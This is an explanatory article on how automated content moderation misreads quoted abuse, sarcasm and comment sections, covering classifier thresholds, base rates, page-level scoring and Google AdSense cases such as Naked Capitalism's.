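# How automated content moderation misreads comment sections, sarcasm and quoted abuse

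## What moderation classifiers do and why the same words can be abuse or not

Content moderation is the practice of deciding which posts, comments and web pages an online service will carry, and on what terms. Because there is so much content to check, large platforms and many newspapers leave part of this work to classifiers, programs that label content or score how likely it is to break a rule. Depending on the result, a platform may delete a post or show it to fewer people, and an advertising network may demonetise a page by no longer placing advertisements on it. Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered Perspective API, a classifier for abusive comments, free of charge since 2017. At its peak it processed 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a critical review of the research that relied on the classifier.

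Much of what people write about abuse repeats the abuse. A newspaper prints a politician's insult because the insult is news, a reader quotes it to object, and another reader repeats it as a joke. A program that classifies the words without accounting for who is speaking, or why, will get some of these wrong.

### From a comment to a decision

Suppose a local paper reports that the town will build a cycle lane, and a reader comments: "Cyclists are turnip-brains." The paper's rules forbid insults. Its comment software sends the text to a classifier, which returns a score between 0 and 1, say 0.86. The software acts on comments that score above a set threshold. Coral's product guide *Toxic Comments* says that Talk, a comment system for news sites, had a default threshold of 0.8 for scores from the Perspective classifier. The cyclist comment exceeds that threshold, so the paper's software might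 hide it, delete it or queue it for a moderator.

Moderation systems score a post and decide what to do with it in separate steps. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and a second system that chooses whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers, whose decisions become further training data. A wrong removal can therefore come from a bad score or a bad rule for acting on scores.

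Operators differ in how much moderation they automate. Jigsaw's Perspective documentation, which the moderation toolkit ModsysML reproduces, advised against fully automated moderation because models will always make some mistakes. Its example was a site with few moderators that publishes every comment scoring below 0.9 and holds the rest for a person to check. Meta removes millions of posts and accounts a day, and its *How technology detects violations* states that most of this happens automatically.

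### Word lists, trained classifiers and language models

The oldest kind of filter is a list of forbidden words. In *Toxic Comment Detection in Online Discussions*, Risch and Krestel say a list is adequate for plain profanity, where one word is enough to classify a comment, but that users evade it with variations and misspellings. A list containing "turnip-brains" would catch the reader's comment and every article that quoted the insult, but would miss "turn1p-brains".

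Trained classifiers came next, and Perspective is the standard example. People label many comments, and a learning algorithm finds patterns that separate those with one label from those with the other. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that the classifier is never given the written rule and has to infer it from the examples. Perspective's main score is for "toxicity", which Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness that would probably make someone leave the conversation. Perspective also scores comments for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity.

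According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective receives only the text, without the speaker, the target or the conversation, so the same sentence gets the same score wherever it appears. They also report that it scored only the first 501 characters, a limit missing from the published documentation. Jigsaw provided a field where developers could send the article or the comment being replied to, but the copy of the documentation at ModsysML marks the feature "coming soon" and states that filling in the field does not change the score.

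Perspective is still running, but Jigsaw will shut it down on 31 December 2026, according to the company's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access after February and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Perspective's approach will continue in tools such as Detoxify, which Hartmann and colleagues call the most used open alternative. Detoxify was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, and its developers warn that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

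The newest kind is the LLM moderator, a large language model that takes a rule and some content and classifies whether the content breaks the rule. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, the developer writes the policy and the model outputs a decision with its reasoning. The developer can change the rule by editing the policy, whereas a trained classifier would need new labels and retraining. A newspaper could therefore write a policy that allows quoting an insult in order to condemn it, which is not possible with Perspective.

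OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform the model, and that running the model on everything is slow and expensive. For some subjects the company therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out material that might matter, and a reasoning model reviews only that material. The reasoning model can clear a quotation that the small classifier flagged by mistake, but it can't catch abuse that the classifier missed. It is also limited to the context the operator provides. A language model given the cyclist comment without the article or the thread is not much better placed than Perspective to interpret it.

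Meta is quickly shifting moderation from people to AI. Language models have replaced half of the company's human review requests, with nine in ten planned for certain types of content by the end of 2026, according to a Financial Times report relayed in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta promises in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that people will still make the most complex and high-impact decisions. Some employees told the Guardian that the new systems often fail to understand nuance, as Harrison Dupré recounts in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026).

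### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A false positive is acceptable content that the system flags, and a false negative is violating content that it misses. Raising the threshold for flagging reduces false positives but increases false negatives, as six comments under the cycle-lane article show. The scores and Councillor Hale are invented.

| Comment | Breaks the rules? | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
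| "I'll run the next one off the road." | Yes | 0.93 |
| "Cyclists are turnip-brains." | Yes | 0.86 |
| "Councillor Hale should apologise for saying 'cyclists are turnip-brains'." | No | 0.81 |
| "You know what we do with vermin, on two wheels or four legs." | Yes | 0.62 |
| "That damn junction is a death trap." | No | 0.55 |
| "The lane opens in May." | No | 0.04 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the system catches all three violations but also flags two acceptable comments. At 0.7, it no longer flags the complaint about the junction, but it misses the remark about vermin, which contains no rude word. At 0.9, it flags only the threat and misses the other two violations. No threshold classifies all six comments correctly, because the demand for an apology scores higher than the veiled abuse about vermin, and moving the threshold doesn't change that order.

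*Directions for NLP Practices Applied to Online Hate Speech Detection* (Fortuna, Domínguez and colleagues, 2022) points out that false negatives leave hateful speech up, false positives punish people who wrote nothing offensive, and marginalised groups often suffer more of both. Setting the threshold is therefore a choice about whom to burden, and companies revise it. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would tune its filters to "require much higher confidence before taking down content", a remark quoted at the start of *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025). All else equal, requiring higher confidence produces fewer false positives and more false negatives.

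The scores are harder to interpret than they look. According to Jigsaw's documentation, a score of 0.9 means that nine in ten people would consider the comment toxic. But in the study *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, only half of the participants agreed about content that Perspective rated 90% likely to be toxic.

Hartmann and colleagues also object that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection in which half the comments were toxic, which is very unlike real comment sections. Suppose 0.8 is the correct probability that a comment from such a collection is toxic, which means odds of 4 to 1. On a site where one comment in twenty is toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1. The same evidence then gives odds of 4 to 19, or a probability of about 17%, so an editor who reads 0.8 as "80% likely to be abuse" could be badly wrong.

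### One insult written five ways

Philosophers of language distinguish using words from mentioning them. In a mention, the writer refers to the words themselves or attributes them to somebody else. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of "Bananas have a peel", which uses the word, and "'Bananas' has 7 letters" and "Dan said 'Bananas'", which mention it. Quoting words to criticise, refute or expose them is called hostile quotation. It is common in counterspeech, speech that answers and opposes hateful or false speech.

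The turnip insult can appear in all of these ways:

| How it appears | Text | What a reader has to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Said directly | "Cyclists are turnip-brains." | The writer means it. |
| Quoted and condemned | "Councillor Hale should apologise for saying 'cyclists are turnip-brains'." | The words are Hale's, and the writer rejects them. |
| Reported as news | "Councillor Hale told Tuesday's meeting that cyclists are turnip-brains." | The words are Hale's, and the writer is passing them on. |
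| Said sarcastically | "Sure, cyclists are turnip-brains, and the man who drove his van into the canal is a genius." | The writer believes the opposite. |
| Posted by a reader | A neutral report on the cycle lane, with "Cyclists are turnip-brains." in the comments below | The publisher wrote the report, and somebody else wrote the comment. |

The same three words appear in every row, so the words alone cannot show which uses are abusive. In the second row, quotation marks and a demand for an apology help distinguish the comment from abuse. But Gligorić and colleagues note that online writers often leave out quotation marks and italics. The news report has neither, and only the phrase "told Tuesday's meeting that" shows that the insult is Hale's. In the sarcastic version, the van in the canal signals the sarcasm. If the writer had stopped after "turnip-brains", a stranger could hardly tell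 the comment from sincere abuse, while a regular who knew the writer as a keen cyclist would get the joke at once. That knowledge is part of the context, which is anything outside the judged words that changes their meaning, such as the speaker, the message replied to, the surrounding text or the place.

The fifth row shows a different problem. The comment uses the insult as an insult, and a moderator would be right to delete it. The error comes from page-level scoring, where a system gives one label to everything at a web address, so a reader's comment can get the article labelled as abuse.

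Real counterspeech shares words with its target in this way. Gligorić and colleagues compared 1,826 pairs of hateful or false statements and replies to them, and found that the longest shared run of words averaged 3.44 words. One post in their collection describes a Covid vaccine as "an experimental gene therapy", and the reply repeats the phrase to call the claim inaccurate.

Many moderation rules already distinguish abuse from quoting or opposing it. TikTok's principles, as quoted by Gligorić and colleagues, exempt counterspeech that does not itself harass anyone. Risch and Krestel summarise the guidelines of a German news site that bans insults but accepts quotations if the commenter labels and sources them. If a classifier on such a site flags abuse that a commenter quotes to condemn it, the flag is a false positive under the site's own rules.

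### How the training labels are made

A trained classifier can learn the difference between these cases only if its training examples reflect that difference, which the usual labelling process tends to lose. Annotators, often recruited through crowd-working websites, read comments and mark each one as abusive or not. Fortuna and colleagues report that three judgements per text is common and that researchers often keep the majority's answer. Jigsaw used three to ten raters and recorded the share who called a comment toxic, so a comment that six out of ten raters called toxic was labelled 0.6.

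Most research in the field considers only text, so an annotator usually has little to go on beyond the comment itself. Annotators can seldom ask the author what a remark meant, as Fortuna and colleagues observe, so they have to guess. Without context, they would probably label "Cyclists are turnip-brains" as "toxic" whether an angry driver or a joking cyclist wrote it. The instructions can also make labels less clear. Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but Hartmann and colleagues found that its annotation scheme required only one of the two.

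Researchers also have to choose which comments to label. Abuse is rare in most comment sections, so a random sample would contain very little of it. They therefore often search for comments that contain words from a list of abusive terms. Risch and Krestel describe a collection of about 25,000 tweets found this way, using a lexicon of hate speech. Annotators labelled 19,190 of them offensive and 1,430 hateful, and only 17% neither.

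The simplest model that Risch and Krestel discuss, naive Bayes, estimates for each word the probability that a comment containing it is toxic, and uses the same figure in every comment. Suppose a researcher searches for "turnip-brains" and finds 200 comments, and annotators correctly label 180 insults as toxic and 20 objections to the insult as non-toxic. The model still learns a probability of 180/200, or 0.9, for the word and applies it to the 20 objections too. Later networks also use neighbouring words and can do better, but only if their training examples include enough of the patterns that separate insults from objections.

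Users of Perspective noticed that it gave high toxicity scores to harmless comments that named a race, religion or gender, such as "I am a gay man", an example cited by Hartmann and colleagues. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* explains that the training labels were correct, but most of the comments containing such terms were toxic, and there were too few harmless ones for the model to learn that the terms are neutral. Jigsaw published the failure and ran a public competition to address it, using about 2 million comments that annotators had marked for mentions of identity as well as toxicity.

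Design choices can have the same effect. Many of the networks that Risch and Krestel survey process a comment word by word and then condense the results with max-pooling, which keeps the strongest signal found anywhere in the comment. Averaging would let a long polite passage outweigh a short insult. Risch and Krestel favour max-pooling because definitions of toxicity typically assume that nothing else in a comment can make up for a toxic part. That assumption is sensible for an insult surrounded by pleasantries, but wrong for the demand that Councillor Hale apologise, where the rest of the sentence makes the quoted words acceptable.

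## How scoring a whole page produces wrong flags

With max-pooling, one toxic phrase can decide the score of a whole comment. Designers of systems that judge web pages also have to choose how to combine the parts, which may include an article, the quotations in it and hundreds of reader comments. Page-level scoring gives all of these a single label, and the publisher can lose its advertising as a result.

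Large companies do not publish their rules for combining the parts of a page, so the steps below show how wrong flags can arise, not how Google's or Meta's systems work. People who build search engines and training data for language models also have to turn web pages into text, and their measurements of what gets lost are good evidence for some of the steps.

Suppose the local paper's report on the cycle lane is 6,000 characters long and has 200 comments of 200 characters each, for a total of 46,000 characters.

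### Turning the page into text

A crawler, a program that downloads web pages automatically, fetches each page as HTML, the code a browser uses to build what readers see. The copy shows the page only as it was when the crawler fetched it. If a reader posts abuse at noon, the crawler comes at 12:05 and a moderator deletes the comment at 12:10, the copy contains abuse that is no longer on the site. The copy can also lack comments that readers see, because many sites load them with a script after the rest of the page, and simple crawlers don't run scripts. In *WCXB*, Foley (2026) assembled 2,008 pages to test how well programs extract text, and 23 of them have no main text until a script runs.

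Next, a program called an extractor strips out the code and keeps the text. Some extractors keep all the text, including menus and cookie notices. Others try to keep only the "main content", and their developers disagree about whether that includes comments. The extraction instructions in *Semantic Outlier Removal with Embedding Models and LLMs* (2025) exclude comments, author names and dates. *ReScraper* (2026) takes a middle position, counting comments as main content on discussion pages such as forums. In *Dripper*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) told their annotators to keep user comments because people wrote them, but to leave out usernames and timestamps because software generated those. *AICC* (2025) also keeps comments and drops timestamps.

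Liu and colleagues wanted the text for training a language model, and leaving out the names makes sense for that. It would be about the worst option for moderation, because the reader's insult stays in the text without the sign that a reader wrote it.

A developer may include comments without deciding to. Trafilatura, for example, extracts comments by default and outputs plain text without formatting, according to its *Core functions* documentation. Bournonville, Dias and colleagues (2025), who tested Trafilatura in *Multilingual Evaluation of Main Content Extractors for Web Pages*, write that extractors generally leave comments out by default.

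Their own measurements fit the documentation better. In one test collection, comments made up 48% of the text that extractors were supposed to return. Bournonville and colleagues removed the comments from this reference text, so any comment an extractor returned counted as a mistake. Precision, the share of returned text that is in the reference text, barely changed for an extractor called Readability (from 0.929 to 0.916) but fell from 0.916 to 0.858 for Trafilatura, as expected if Trafilatura returns comments more often.

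Web developers label the parts of a page with names called classes, and some extractors discard any part whose class name relates to comments. On forums, this removes the discussion itself. Foley measured extractors with F1, a score between 0 and 1 that falls when an extractor misses wanted text or returns unwanted text. The six leading systems scored between 0.87 and 0.93 on articles, but between 0.52 and 0.79 on forums. Conversely, if the local paper's developer had named the comment section "readers-say", an extractor that looks for "comment" might treat it as part of the article.

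Such differences can change what later programs decide. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same filtering procedure on the same web pages three times, using a different extractor each time. Of the pages that survived at least one run, 61% survived only one. The procedure selects good training text, so this figure is not an error rate for moderation. Some of the disagreement could come from the procedure's removal of near-duplicates, since different runs can drop different copies of a text. But removing duplicates again from the combined pages cut the text by only 7–8%, so most of the disagreement seems to come from the extraction.

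For the cycle-lane page, an extractor that keeps comments might return this:

> Councillor Hale told Tuesday's meeting that cyclists are turnip-brains. The lane opens in May. Cyclists are turnip-brains. Rubbish, my mother cycles.

On the website, a box and a username show that a reader wrote the third sentence, and an indent shows that the fourth is a reply to it. In the plain text, the newspaper seems to agree with Hale and then disagree. Many sites also set off long quotations with an indent or a coloured bar instead of quotation marks, and if the extractor drops this formatting, the quoted abuse reads as the journalist's own words. Liu and colleagues call this a dilemma, because removing the code makes a page much shorter but also removes the cues that separate the main content from the rest.

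### Cutting and splitting

Web pages are often too long for a classifier. Liu and colleagues found that 29.3% of 14,000 sampled pages exceeded 32,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and 21.0% exceeded 128,000. Those figures are for raw code. The extracted text is far shorter but can still be too long. The 2023 version of Microsoft's moderation service accepts at most 10,000 characters per request, according to Microsoft's *Content Safety Service*. The median article in Foley's development set has 9,669 characters of main content, so an ordinary article can nearly fill a request on its own.

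One solution is to cut the text off at the limit. With a limit of 10,000 characters, the classifier would receive the cycle-lane article and the first 20 comments, but not the other 180. The site may put the newest, oldest or most popular comments first, so changing the sort order could change the result for an article that nobody has edited. Perspective's limit of 501 characters would cut the text off long before the end of the article.

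The other solution is to split the text and score each piece. LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail* describes a tool that does this for requests to language models. When text exceeds Microsoft's limit, the tool splits it at the spaces between words, so the cycle-lane page would become five pieces. OpenAI-DotNet's *Class ModerationsEndpoint* describes a code library for OpenAI's services that uses pieces of up to 1,000 characters by default, each repeating the last 100 characters of the one before. It would split the same page into 51 pieces.

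Splitting a page at spaces keeps words whole but can still cut a sentence in two. One piece could end with "Councillor Hale should apologise for saying" and the next could begin with "cyclists are turnip-brains", which now looks like a plain insult. Repeating 100 characters between pieces may fit the complete sentence into the earlier piece, but the later piece could still start at the insult, and one flagged piece may be enough to flag the page. An overlap also can't carry over a remark such as "All the quotations below come from the councillor's leaflet" from several paragraphs earlier. Newer language models can take in the whole page at once, which avoids the cuts, but they may still misread it.

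### Scoring the pieces

Flattening a page into a single block of text can remove information that the classifier could have used. An older version of Google's *Perspective Comment Analyzer API* reference lists separate scores for attacks on the article's author, on another commenter and on the publisher. Perspective did not take the article or earlier comments into account, but even a classifier that did would gain little from flattened text, because nothing in it marks where the article ends and each comment begins.

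Classifiers also differ in how precisely they locate a problem. The same Perspective reference describes scores for individual stretches of text, with their start and end positions, as well as a summary score for the whole. Microsoft's service returns one severity level for each category of harm and does not mark the passage responsible, except for matches with a customer's own list of forbidden terms. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide (2026) describes one flag and one set of category scores for each input. If such a service receives the end of an article together with 20 comments and returns a high score for hate, the operator can't tell from the score whether the article or a comment caused it.

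OpenAI warns developers that a model's answer may trigger a flag merely by discussing harmful content, even when it is a refusal. It advises them to treat the scores as signals, "not as an automatic blocking decision".

### Combining the scores

The system must now turn many scores into one verdict. In both of the public tools that split text, one flagged piece is enough: LiteLLM blocks the entire request, and OpenAI-DotNet stops at that piece and reports the whole text as flagged. If an article opens with Hale's insult and spends the next ten paragraphs condemning it, the classifier in OpenAI-DotNet may never receive the condemnation. This rule makes sense for a request to a language model, since one dangerous instruction is enough to do harm. But the more comments a page has, the more likely it is that at least one will be wrongly flagged, and the whole page with it.

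Suppose all 200 comments on the cycle-lane page are harmless, and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless comment in a thousand. The chance that it gets all 200 right is 0.999^200, or about 82%. If the highest comment score decides whether the page is flagged, the system therefore has about an 18% chance of flagging it wrongly. With 1,000 comments, the chance is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. To wrongly flag no more than 1% of pages with 200 harmless comments, the classifier could misjudge only about one harmless comment in 20,000.

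Averaging the scores has the opposite fault. Suppose one comment is a real threat that scores 0.95, and the other 199 score 0.02 each. The average is (0.95 + 199 × 0.02) / 200, or about 0.025. With a threshold of 0.8, the system misses the threat, and it would not flag the page until 168 of the 200 comments scored 0.95.

A designer could also require two flagged comments before the system acts. That removes most of the wrong flags on pages with 200 comments, but the system will usually not act on a single threat.

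| Rule for flagging the page | Wrongly flagged, 200 harmless comments | Wrongly flagged, 1,000 harmless comments | One real threat among 200 comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The highest score exceeds the threshold | 18% | 63% | Caught |
| At least two scores exceed the threshold | 1.7% | 26% | Usually missed |
| The average exceeds the threshold | Almost never | Almost never | Missed |

The percentages are correct only if mistakes are independent, meaning that one wrong flag makes another neither more nor less likely. That is unrealistic, because comments under the same article share a subject, a vocabulary and often a quotation. Suppose the classifier still misjudges one harmless comment in a thousand overall, but the rate is 0.91% under the one article in ten that covers a subject such as racism or crime, and 0.01% elsewhere. If the highest score decides and every article has 200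 comments, the system now wrongly flags about 10% of all pages instead of 18%. But it flags 84% of the pages on the difficult subjects and only 2% of the others, so a newspaper that reports on racism would find most of that coverage flagged.

### Why most flags can be wrong when violations are rare

Even a system that rarely misjudges a page can produce mostly wrong flags. If 10,000 of 1,000,000 pages (1%) break the rules, a system that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the other 990,000 will make 9,000 correct flags and 19,800 wrong ones. More than two thirds of its flags are wrong, although it judges about 98% of all pages correctly.

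Researchers can easily overlook this problem because their test collections contain so much abuse. *NaijaHate* (2024) reports that 31% of the content in English hate-speech collections is hateful, compared with 0.16% of posts in a representative sample from Nigerian Twitter. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had people label 540,000 tweets from a single day and estimated that an average of 0.29% were hateful across eight languages. The next table shows the same imaginary system's results on a million items at each of these rates.

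| Share that breaks the rules | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31% (English test collections) | 279,000 | 13,800 | 95% |
| 1% (the example above) | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| 0.29% (tweets in eight languages) | 2,610 | 19,942 | 12% |
| 0.16% (Nigerian tweets) | 1,440 | 19,968 | 7% |

The system performs equally well in every row. A developer testing it on a typical collection would report that 95% of its flags were correct, but a platform then using it on real posts would find that about 90% were wrong.

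Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold at which a classifier caught most of the hateful tweets while keeping most of its flags correct. The classifiers were better at ranking, and about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. Because only 0.29% of all tweets were hateful, roughly one in 22 of those top-scoring tweets was hateful. A human reviewer could find a lot of hate speech by checking them, but a system that penalised them all would be wrong about 95% of the time.

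These are rates for tweets, and nobody has published a comparable figure for whole web pages. The rate for pages would also depend on whether comments count. If 0.29% of comments were hateful and they were scattered at random, 44% of pages with 200 comments would contain at least one, and the highest-score rule would flag those pages even if the classifier made no mistakes. Real comment sections will differ, since newspapers delete much of the abuse and the rest tends to collect under certain articles. Still, a publisher can't infer from a large number of wrongly penalised pages that the classifier is inaccurate.

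### Three different complaints

Publishers who lose advertising over a page may call any of three things an error.

The classifier may have misread a harmless passage, such as the demand that Councillor Hale apologise. In that case, the flag is wrong whether or not comments count as part of the page. *HateDay* (2024) reports that a harmless tweet asking whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans" received a very high hate score.

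The classifier may also have classified an abusive comment correctly, but the system attached the label to the article above it, attributing a reader's words to the newspaper. A better classifier would not fix this, because the mistake comes from the extractor that merged the texts or the rule that combined the scores.

An operator's policy may treat comments as part of the page, as Google's does for sites that carry its advertising. A flag for an abusive comment is then correct under the policy, and a publisher who objects to the flag is objecting to the policy.

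Of the three cases, only the misread passage is plainly a classification error. The publisher sees a penalised page and perhaps the name of a category, so it can't tell the cases apart without knowing which passage triggered the flag and what the policy covers.

### Should a page have one label?

Readers and advertisers do see a page as a whole. A bicycle shop whose advertisement appears beside the comment "I'll run the next one off the road" gains little from knowing that the newspaper didn't write it. The newspaper also chose to open the comments, can delete them, and earns money from the visits they bring. If comments never counted, a site could put one bland paragraph above a long thread of abuse and keep its advertising. On a forum, users write nearly everything, so a score that excluded their posts would cover almost none of the page.

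A newspaper has much less control over 200 strangers than over its own staff, and under the highest-score rule its risk of being flagged grows with every comment. Anyone who dislikes an article can threaten its income by posting abuse beneath it. Articles about hatred are probably the most exposed, since they both quote abuse and attract it. An editor can't tell from a single label for the whole page which comment to delete, so the safest response may be to close the comments, which also silences readers who were arguing against the abuse.

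Treating reading a whole page and labelling a whole page as separate decisions resolves part of the disagreement. A moderator needs to read the article to understand a comment such as "Serves him right", but can still label only that comment.

Whether a label for the whole page is enough evidence depends on the penalty. It is enough for keeping an advertisement off a page that contains abuse, whoever wrote the abuse. But removing the article, or listing the newspaper as a source of hate speech, is justified only if the newspaper's own words break the rules, and a label based on both the article and its readers' comments is poor evidence of that.

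## Case reports from publishers penalised over comments and quotations

Several publishers have written about losing advertising over a label they thought was wrong. The cases below all concern Google, whose AdSense service places advertisements on other companies' websites and shares the revenue with them.

### Google's rules for pages with comments

Publishers that carry Google's advertisements are responsible for everything on their pages, whoever wrote it. Google's *User-generated content overview* lists comments, images, usernames and likes as user-generated content, which must follow the same rules as the publisher's own articles. Google acknowledges there that users act independently of the site and can post anything, and it expects publishers to prepare for that.

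Before 2017, Google could remove all of its advertising from a site because of a comment under one article. In April of that year, Google announced that it would start removing ads from single pages, according to MarTech's *Google expands AdSense hate speech policy, launches page-level ad removal capabilities*. Rick Summers, who led Google's work on publisher policies, said that comment sections "can be prone to abuse" and that acting on one page was more proportionate. The same announcement widened the hate speech rule to cover content that disparaged people over a characteristic such as race or religion, even if it did not promote violence.

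Under the new system, Google removes ads from a flagged page, emails the publisher and keeps running ads on the rest of the site, according to its *Introducing page-level enforcements and a new Policy center*. In *More ads transparency for publishers*, Google promised to show publishers why it had acted and what violations it had found. It still removes ads from the whole site if violations in the comments are "pervasive", but in 2017 a spokesperson would not tell Digiday how many penalised pages that takes.

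Google "strongly" encourages publishers who can't moderate their comments to move the comments to a separate page without ads. The comments then have their own web address, so abuse in them should no longer affect the label on the article. But the publisher earns nothing from the comment page, and readers have to leave the article to join the discussion.

Google's wording is less clear about quotations. Google prohibits content that incites hatred or disparages groups, which seems to allow journalists to quote such content in order to condemn it. But in a recap of its 2024 policies, Google tells publishers that ads should not appear beside content that "contains derogatory terms". Taken literally, that covers every article that prints a slur, even one that argues against using it, so a flag on quoted abuse could be correct under this wording but a mistake under the first.

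### How many pages Google penalises

Google blocked or restricted ads on more than 480 million pages in 2025 and took action against more than 245,000 whole sites, according to its *2025 Ads Safety Report*. Most of the pages, 409 million, had sexual content. "Dangerous and derogatory" content, the category for hate speech, harassment and threats, accounted for 20.5 million, or about 4%. AI systems contributed to detection and enforcement on more than 467 million of the pages, but that figure doesn't show how much they contributed or how many of these pages a person also looked at.

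The totals vary enormously from year to year. *Simplifying our content policies for publishers* (Spencer, 2019) reports that Google removed ads from nearly 28 million pages in 2018. Google gives a figure of more than 2.1 billion for 2023, and the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz relays one of 1.3 billion for 2024. The 2025 report doesn't explain that year's fall to 480 million, which could mean that publishers broke fewer rules or that Google changed how it counted violations or enforced the rules.

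That report also gives no error rate for pages. The accuracy figure Google does advertise, in *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them*, is an 80% reduction in incorrect suspensions of advertisers. This figure does not cover the websites that carry the ads, and Google does not say how many incorrect suspensions there were before the reduction.

Since February 2024, European law has required online intermediaries to report the error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. But Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers only Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, not publishers' pages in AdSense.

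The nearest figures come from appeals. In the first half of 2025, Google reversed 247,357 decisions on YouTube after complaints from the EU and upheld 193,764, so 56% of the complaints it decided succeeded. Most of the reversals concerned restrictions on payments to people who make videos, which are a similar penalty. Advertisers in the EU won 30% of their appeals (780,634 of 2,632,602), according to figures that Google (2026) submitted under a European code on disinformation. These percentages show that Google often reverses its decisions on appeal, but they are not error rates, because people who expect to win are more likely to appeal.

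### Naked Capitalism

Naked Capitalism is an American finance and economics website whose editor writes under the name Yves Smith. On 4 March 2024, the agency that handles the site's advertising emailed Smith to say that Google had flagged the site for violent extremism, hateful content, harmful health claims and opposition to vaccination. The agency wrote that Google would stop serving ads there completely if the flags continued and the site didn't fix the content. Smith says Google had raised no objections in more than 16 years.

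The agency attached a spreadsheet with 16 entries. Two of them gave the same address, and another was a category page, an automatically generated list of the site's articles on technology. That leaves 14 posts, out of about 20,000 that the site had published since 2018. Ten of the 14 dated from 2022 or earlier. Six were news round-ups, which consist mainly of links to other publications with excerpts and remarks. Google gave reasons for only eight posts:

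| Post | Google's tags, in plain words | What the site suspects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tom Engelhardt on the book *Blowback* | Anti-vaccination, hateful, false claim about democracy, harmful health claim | A mention of Trump's claims about the 2020 election |
| Rajiv Sethi on Robert F. Kennedy Jr. | Anti-vaccination | A vaccine claim that Sethi examines and rejects |
| A report on Latin American leaders threatening to boycott a US summit | False claim about democracy | No clear candidate |
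| John Helmer on how the war might redraw the map of Ukraine | Sensitive event | The word "smashed", or the forecast of Russian gains |
| News round-up, 6 January 2023 | Harmful health claims, anti-vaccination, hateful | Criticism of vaccine mandates, and a headline about a Nazi collaborator |
| News round-up, 4 May 2023 | Anti-vaccination | A medical journal's findings on fading immunity |
| News round-up, 31 January 2024 | Hateful | A satirical song in the comments |
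| Mark Ames on an ISIS propagandist | Violence or gore | A photograph of a severed head |

Google did not mark the passages it objected to, so the last column is guesswork, though the photograph is a fairly safe guess.

Engelhardt's essay received the most tags. It looks back at *Blowback*, Chalmers Johnson's book about the consequences of American empire, and suggests that Donald Trump's success is another of them. One sentence mentions "his insistence that the 2020 election was 'fake' or 'rigged'". Google does not allow ads beside claims that the result was illegitimate, and Smith suspects that a program mistook the claim for Engelhardt's own. The paragraph begins with "He" and identifies Trump only at the end, as "Blowback Donald". A program that scored the paragraph in isolation would have had little evidence of who "he" was.

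It would still have had the quotation marks and the words "his insistence that", which show that Engelhardt is reporting somebody else's claim. If Smith's guess is right, the program mistook a clearly marked quotation for the writer's own claim. But the sentence can explain only one of the four tags. The essay has nothing about vaccines or health. Some of the comments touch on Covid policy, and the first one quotes an article about the defeat of American proposals at the World Health Organization. The health tags may have come from those comments, although Smith considers them harmless.

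Sethi, an economist at Barnard College, discussed Kennedy's claim that Pfizer's Covid vaccine reduces deaths from Covid but increases deaths from other causes by a larger number. Sethi wrote, "I believe that the claim is false", but added that it was "not outrageous" and that the evidence was ambiguous enough to create doubts. Google tagged the post as anti-vaccination. The journalist Matt Taibbi, who covered Smith's case in Racket News' *Meet the AI-Censored?*, thought this was typical of moderation systems, which "can't distinguish between advocacy and criticism".

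Taibbi may be right, but the comments make the case harder to judge. In a footnote, Smith mentions that readers debated the safety and effectiveness of the vaccines under Sethi's post, and that some "made sloppy statements that other readers beat up". If one of those statements caused the tag, the classifier may have classified it correctly, and the page would violate Google's rules whatever Sethi had argued.

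The round-ups are similarly difficult because they mix quotations with the site's own opinions. The January 2023 round-up quoted a study of 267,847 people in Indiana, which found that mortality was 37% lower among the vaccinated than among the previously infected. The site's writer then argued against compulsory vaccination and added that "we mandated the wrong thing (vaccines)". A reader of the whole passage would see an argument about mandates, but a program that scored only the last remark might well classify it as opposition to vaccines. In the May round-up, the writer followed a review of 40 studies on fading immunity with a sarcastic remark about an old official assurance: "Remember 'You are protected?' Good times."

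Smith could find only one possible reason for the "hateful" tag on the January 2023 round-up, a headline from the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reporting that Ukraine's parliament had quoted a Nazi collaborator. The headline repeated some of the collaborator's words. If the headline triggered the tag, Google penalised the site for linking to a newspaper that had exposed the quotation.

Smith found nothing objectionable in the 31 January 2024 round-up itself. The first comment was a reader's parody of a Hall & Oates song, in the voice of an Israeli sniper who shoots children in Gaza out of boredom. The parody condemns the sniper by letting him boast, but a program that took it literally would find a speaker who enjoys killing children and calls one of them "some Arab kid in sandals". Smith's lawyer considered the song acceptable to advertisers, but I doubt every advertiser would agree, even with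 the joke explained.

 

"Hateful" would then be the wrong label for the song, while keeping ads away from it could still be a sensible decision.

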